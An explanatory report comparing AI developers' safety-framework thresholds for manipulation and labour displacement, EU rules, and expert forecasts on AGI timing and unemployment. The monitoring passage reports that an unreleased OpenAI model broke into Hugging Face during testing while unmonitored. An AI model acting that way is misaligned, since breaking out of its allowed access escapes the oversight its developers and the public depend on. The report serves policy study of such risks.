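Once a model reaches the critical level itself, Google must protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google considers stronger security too burdensome for this risk, because manipulation does its damage slowly and society can defend itself. The company must also develop safeguards against misuse, such as monitoring and user checks, and make a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve that case before the model's release.

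Google may treat a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to release a model, on the grounds that another persuasive model adds little risk if people can already use one. This reasoning is sound for any single model, but if every company followed it, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them.

Google DeepMind (2026) judges persuasive ability through experiments with human participants, such as the one by Akbulut and colleagues. The researchers measure changes in participants' attitudes and behaviour, and how often the model attempts manipulation. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level.

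Experiments like these can show that a model causes substantial change, which is the first half of Google's condition. A shift of 10 points in opinion, or a rise of 13 to 20 percentage points in the share of people who sign a petition, could reasonably count. Harm "at severe scale" depends on how many people talk to the model and who controls it, which the experiments cannot establish. Google has to judge that part, so two careful assessors could disagree about whether a model had reached the level, even given the same results.

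### Anthropic and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

Anthropic considered persuasion when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, but left it out because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. Earlier that year, its researchers had found that arguments written by Claude 3 Opus changed people's minds about as much as arguments written by people. Because the policy had no persuasion threshold, this result triggered no safeguards. Anthropic's terms of use ban influence operations regardless of how persuasive the model is.

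The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework of July 2025 has two thresholds for each risk. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, while one that crosses the "red line" should not be developed or released any further. The laboratory reported that most of the models it tested had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and none had crossed the red line. It is the only one of the four developers to report that current models have passed a persuasion threshold that calls for extra safeguards.

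The condition is a "significant" shift in the opinions of people or of other models. In their February 2026 update, Liu and colleagues tested ten new models by having language models try to persuade one another, and found the latest reasoning models much more capable than earlier generations. Like other tests with simulated voters, this is weak evidence of how well the models persuade people. They also developed a training method that reduced shifts in models' opinions by up to 62%. Because the method makes the models themselves harder to persuade, it might help an AI agent resist a manipulative chatbot but not help a voter do so.

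### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright, whatever the model's capability. Since February 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU that does all of the following:

- uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
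- leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made
- causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A randomised experiment could help to prove the third condition by showing how many more people made a decision than would have otherwise, though it could not identify which of them the system had swayed. The last condition is the hardest to apply to politics. If a chatbot posing as neutral persuades someone to vote for a different party, a court may not consider any harm to that person significant, even if thousands of such votes change who governs.

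The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it. The code names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. It defines this as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at powerful decision-makers (quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, 2025).

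Each company has to turn this definition into its own threshold, and METR's draft shows how difficult that is. For hacking, the draft proposes a threshold of succeeding half the time at challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. For manipulation, METR left the tier blank and wrote that the developer should define a measurable one. The two persuasion tests it lists as examples measured the effect of single pieces of text, although the code particularly emphasises long conversations and people who do not realise they are being influenced.

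According to METR, each risk should have at least one tier that the developer's models have not yet reached. OpenAI's public framework has no such tier for manipulation. However, that document is a summary, and the full version OpenAI keeps for regulators may include one.

### No threshold for lost jobs

None of these documents specifies a number of lost jobs, or a level of ability at paid work, at which a company must act to protect workers. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. Google's framework also tracks manipulation. OpenAI's June 2026 policy agenda discusses the workforce under "AI resilience", separately from model safety (OpenAI, 2026).

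Mass displacement could meet OpenAI's standard for severity. If five million people earning $60,000 a year lost their jobs to AI, they would lose $300 billion in annual pay. But displacement would probably not meet OpenAI's requirement that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because jobs disappear over months or years and governments can support the people who lose them. Displacement fits California's law on frontier AI even less well. As OpenAI summarises it, a catastrophic risk under that law involves more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, and lost wages are not property damage.

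Google has one threshold for replacing workers, but it covers only the company's own AI researchers. A model reaches it if it can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at about the same total cost. This is close to a break-even condition for unsupervised AI, and an employer in any industry could write a similar one. Google's concern, however, is that AI would then improve too fast for anyone to control. The threshold requires very strong protection against theft of the model, but no support for researchers whose work is automated.

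European rules leave some room for a labour threshold. METR's draft lists economic security among the wider risks a developer should review, so a company could choose to assess displacement and set a tier for it. Existing employment law covers the layoffs themselves. Large US employers must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and since 2025 New York has asked them to indicate on the notice form whether automation was a cause. These rules provide information about job losses, but they do not require support for workers when AI reaches a particular capability level.

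### General intelligence as an economic threshold

The best-known threshold for AI at work is OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to AGI first.

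The definition leaves open whether "most" refers to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the pay they earn. If it refers to pay, and 45% of pay is for physical work that AI cannot do, AI would have to outperform people at 91% of the remaining work to meet the definition. In 2026 tests, the best model beat professionals on most GDPval tasks, which are nearly all digital, but failed most projects on the Remote Labor Index, so the results don't settle whether AI meets the definition.

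AGI by this definition is also a poor threshold for labour displacement. An employer can cut jobs once AI and its human supervision cost no more than the workers they replace, which can happen long before AI outperforms people. A system that outperforms everyone may displace nobody at first if it costs too much to run.

Defining AGI by profit ties it less closely to jobs. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI in their contract as a system that could earn about $100 billion in profit. A company could reach that figure by making $100 in profit from each of a billion people, without putting any of them out of work. The definition mattered because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end at AGI. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim to have reached AGI.

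### Support that starts automatically

Governments can also tie help for workers to employment statistics, without measuring AI. In the US, extended unemployment benefits already start when a state's unemployment passes set levels. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 that the government send people money once the three-month average unemployment rate was half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested a similar approach for AI, in which expanded benefits would start when measures of displacement passed preset levels and end when conditions improved.

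The choice of indicator matters a great deal. In the ADP payroll data, the shortfall of young workers in exposed occupations came to about 0.7% of all employment by June 2026. Even if all the missing workers had been unemployed, this would have raised unemployment by only about 0.2 points a year, far too slowly to set off Sahm's trigger. Longer unemployment benefits would not have helped many of them, because Americans generally need recent earnings to qualify and most of these people were never hired.

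A trigger based on young people's employment in exposed occupations would respond sooner, but something other than AI might set it off. Employment in this group began to fall in 2020, before AI could plausibly have been the cause. A government could decide that the cause doesn't matter, since someone who cannot find a first job needs help whether the reason is AI or remote work. America's experience with Trade Adjustment Assistance supports this approach. Workers who lost jobs to imports had to petition the government and wait for officials to establish that trade was responsible, and it would usually be harder to prove that AI was.

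### Capability or use?

A capability trigger lets a company act before a model harms the public. OpenAI's threshold for hacking worked this way in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company found its unreleased Astra model might have reached the critical level. It put its largest training run on hold and paused some other training for about two weeks. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, confirms that the model met the threshold and describes stronger safeguards and a refusal to create working demonstrations of attacks.

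Early action would also help with persuasion, because evidence of manipulation that emerges after polling day seldom changes the result. If a developer publishes a model's weights, early action is also the only chance to control the model, because nobody can recall the copies or monitor how people use them on their own computers.

The main objection is that persuasive ability is a poor predictor of harm unless reach is also known. The campaign chatbot in the earlier example, which moved people by 3 points, would shift the overall vote by about 0.01 points if 1% of voters talked to it and by 0.6 points if half did. A capability test would give it the same score in both cases. Models would also have already passed a threshold set at the level of human experts, although nobody has identified an election that AI persuasion decided. This supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring, which can at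 least show who is using a model for politics and on what scale.

The objection is much weaker when the target is a few powerful people. An AI that could talk a minister, or an engineer with access to a company's systems, into a disastrous decision would not need to persuade millions of people. The EU's definition includes such decision-makers, but experiments on paid volunteers provide little evidence of how people in these positions would respond.

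Monitoring also depends on knowing which models to monitor. In 2026, during testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI had not been monitoring it. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The monitoring OpenAI has since introduced adds roughly 20% to computing costs, so companies have a reason to reserve it for models that a capability test has marked as dangerous. If the danger is a slant in a company's own assistant, the company would be monitoring itself.

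A threshold based on reach would fit the risk from popular assistants better than one based on persuasive skill. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections. A similar rule could require outside audits for political bias once enough of a country's voters used an assistant, regardless of how persuasive it was in tests.

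The case for monitoring use is even stronger for jobs. Customers pay for models that are good at work, so a company that held one back for that reason would also withhold its benefits. Employment figures arrive within months, and money can make up for a lost wage but not a lost election. However, a government needs years to expand training or build a benefits system that covers people looking for their first job. If it waits for unemployment to rise, help will come too late for the first people who need it. Rising scores on tests of paid work could justify passing the laws and collecting better data now, with payments tied to employment figures.

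## Expert forecasts

Leaders of AI companies expect AI to match people at most office work within about three years, whereas outside experts expect it to meet a stricter version of that standard around 2050. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has warned that unemployment could reach 10–20% by 2030, but the typical economist expects about 5%, or 6% if AI advances rapidly.

### Panels and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In spring 2026 it asked them when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

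- it can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they perform
- running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

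Like OpenAI's definition of AGI, this milestone is a poor guide to when workers would lose their jobs. An AI that met both conditions could still cost five times as much as the worker, and few employers would pay that for routine work.

An earlier survey shows how much the wording of a milestone can affect forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of this 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. They gave a 50% chance that by 2047 AI could, unaided, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and a 50% chance that by 2116 machines could do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The dates are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, defines the two milestones in similar terms.

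Perhaps the word "occupation" made people think of customers, trust and responsibility, which a list of tasks leaves out. Whatever the reason, the answers to two nearly equivalent questions were 69 years apart, so neither date deserves much confidence. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two sets of answers and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

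### Predictions by company leaders

In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. He has not withdrawn the warning. In June 2026 he argued that large and lasting job losses might be inherent in a technology that replicates so much of human thinking, according to ifeng's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026).

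Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he did not see a significant effect of AI on the US labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents this as contradicting the forecast by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, but both could be right because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei's forecast runs to 2030.

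*How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that the extreme scenario described earlier, in which nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030, also comes from Anthropic. The scenario describes what would follow if AI progressed very fast, but does not predict that it will.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times in February 2026 to expect "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks", according to ARY News' *Microsoft AI chief predicts end of white-collar work in 18 months* (2026). He said AI would fully automate most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers do at a computer within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027. The prediction about performance looks plausible for documents and spreadsheets, because AI already matches professionals on most GDPval tasks.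 Full automation would also require AI to be reliable enough to work unchecked, and none of the models Epoch AI tested in November met Epoch's standard for employees.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he initially gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2028. On 25 November 2026 he provisionally raised his estimate to 65% for reaching it before 2028, according to Digg. Legg's colleague Demis Hassabis expects AGI, which he defines as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

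All four have a financial interest in what people believe about AI, which can push their forecasts in either direction. Suleyman said in the same interview that Microsoft expected "professional-grade AGI" to win a large share of the business market, according to TechSpot's *AI could wipe out most white-collar jobs* (2026). A product that can do a lawyer's work is worth far more than one that edits a lawyer's emails. But predictions of mass unemployment can alarm the public and prompt regulation. ifeng notes that Amodei, Sam Altman and other executives have begun to talk more about productivity and new opportunities, and cites a Business Insider report that links the change to their companies' preparations to go public.

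Company leaders also see models before outsiders do. In April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took a person about 1.5 hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release. People at Anthropic were better placed than the panel to predict this. Such access is a good reason to take leaders seriously on what AI will be able to do next year, but it gives them no special insight into how quickly a hospital or an insurer will reorganise its staff.

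### Why economists expect less unemployment

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, along with AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, customer-service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and works as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

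The median economist expected US unemployment of 5% in 2030 under slow or moderate AI progress and 6% under rapid progress. In a labour force of about 167 million, 6% is about 10 million people, while Amodei's range of 10% to 20% would be 17 to 33 million.

The unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking for work, and the economists expected more people to do so. If AI progress is rapid, they expected about 59% of adults to be in the labour force in 2030, compared with 61% in their overall forecast, a difference of about 5 million people. By 2050 the share would fall to 55%, and Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI.

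The economists most often cited slow adoption as their reason for expecting modest economic growth even from very capable AI. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected workers to move into care and service work, which would grow from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly.

These forecasts may be too close to historical norms because the survey showed past data prominently beside each question. The economists who answered were also younger and less widely published than those invited, although Karger and colleagues adjusted the results for experience and location.

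### Where the disagreement comes from

| Milestone | Forecast | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the cognitive tasks most people typically do | Legg: 65% chance before 2028 | Capability |
| AI fully automates most professional tasks done at a computer | Suleyman: by August 2027 | Capability or use, depending on what he meant |
| AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert panel: about 40% chance by 2050 | Capability |
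| Unemployment reaches 10–20% | Amodei: possible by 2030 | Social effect |

Legg's forecast and the expert panel's differ partly because they concern different milestones. When Legg gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, he expected "full AGI", which would include achievements like developing new scientific theories, three to six years later. That suggests a date between 2031 and 2034 for a milestone at least as demanding in ability as the panel's, but the panel's date is still some 16 years later. The cost limit in the panel's milestone might explain a little of the remaining gap, but most of it must come from different views of how fast AI will progress.

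Some forecast milestones sound like labour displacement but don't require any job losses. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines this as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The choice is hypothetical, so the company could reach the milestone and keep every engineer.

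Differing views of AI progress explain almost none of economists' disagreement about unemployment. Karger and colleagues found that about 84% of the variation in the 2030 forecasts came from each economist's own uncertainty. Nearly all the rest came from economists expecting different effects from the same level of AI, and only 0.2% came from disagreement about which level AI would reach.

A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If, for example, they all expected unemployment to be 6% under rapid progress and 5% otherwise, an economist who gave rapid progress a 6.7% chance would forecast 5.07% unemployment, and one who gave it a 20% chance would forecast 5.2%. Forecasts can easily differ by much more when economists disagree about how quickly firms will adopt AI or how many new jobs will appear.

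The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He may be right about the wider debate. Someone who imagines AI slightly better than people and someone who imagines AI vastly better would both choose the rapid scenario, so the survey would record their disagreement as one about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because the written explanations suggest most respondents pictured similar abilities. But they acknowledge that the survey may not have captured the most extreme views in the AI industry.

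Amodei's forecast seems to depend on both how fast AI progresses and how the economy responds. Economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2030 rises only to 6% if they assume rapid AI progress. To reach 10%, they would also have to expect firms to adopt AI faster, or displaced workers to find fewer new jobs.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement calling for urgent preparation. Cunningham organised it with Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek. Within days it had nearly 2,000 signatories, from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

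The statement warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It names large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build institutions that steer it towards complementing people.

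The statement that Daron Acemoglu signed gives no probability, no unemployment rate and no level of AI ability at which jobs would disappear. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *'We are driving in the fog'* that it is neither a policy platform nor a set of predictions. Acemoglu could therefore sign it a month after standing by his low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. In a June Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth (beSpacific, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

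The statement is good evidence that economists with very different expectations consider the risk serious enough to prepare for. Some signatories work for AI companies, including the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) notes that Korinek was on leave at Anthropic. But commercial interest can't easily explain such a broad list of signatories.

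### Forecasts about persuasion

Forecasts with dates seem to be much rarer for AI persuasion than for AI's effects on work. The clearest is Altman's 2023 prediction of superhuman persuasion. It came true for typed conversations with strangers, but it did not specify any effect on elections.

The most relevant panel forecast concerns democracy as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are, and the median expert expected little change. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would also be authoritarian. Those who expected more authoritarian states mostly cited surveillance, censorship and repression, which do not require AI to persuade anyone.

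The same panel expected AI to increase fraud, a form of manipulation whose losses are easier to count. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert forecast $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Many respondents cited deepfakes and personalised messages as causes. These totals include crimes that involve no deception by AI.

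Forecasts of AI's effect on elections may be rare partly because nobody could score them. Unemployment forecasts can be checked against the official rate, but no official statistic records how many votes AI changed. Forecasters could instead predict something measurable, such as the share of voters who will ask a chatbot about an election, or the largest effect on vote choice that a randomised experiment will find a month after participants talk to a chatbot.

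### How past forecasts turned out

In 1965 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award, predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". He was wrong about the technology by decades, whereas Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists was wrong mainly about jobs. Simon knew as much about AI as anyone at the time, so his error shows that expertise and early access do not guarantee a good forecast.

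Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with results over 18 months. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

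Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the advances they expected in six months usually took six to 18. Todd is on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and was also scoring his own forecasts, but he reports his misses. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

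AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher on company leaders. It had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The misses include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are too few to establish a success rate. The ledger also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd would call it a little optimistic.

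Forecasters also tend to follow the latest news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters and finds that almost all who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, while everyone who did so between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in April and May 2026, before that year's breakthroughs in mathematics, so its median of 2050 may be out of date.

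Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or growth by now. They have been right, and the data show no widespread job losses. But predictions of little change are usually right over a year or two, so this record is weak evidence of how well the same people would foresee a sharp break.

Adoption has also been faster than expected. Most of the panel thought AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected AI to assist with about 10% of work hours in 2030, up from 3.35% in 2024. If the two measures are comparable and use keeps growing at the same pace, the share of AI-assisted work will reach 10% around the end of 2027.

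Economists have not yet changed their job forecasts in response to faster AI progress. Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of a separate panel surveyed in February 2026, which considered rapid progress more likely but made much the same economic forecasts. For unemployment to reach Amodei's range, economists would have to be wrong about both how quickly AI improves and how employers and displaced workers respond to it.
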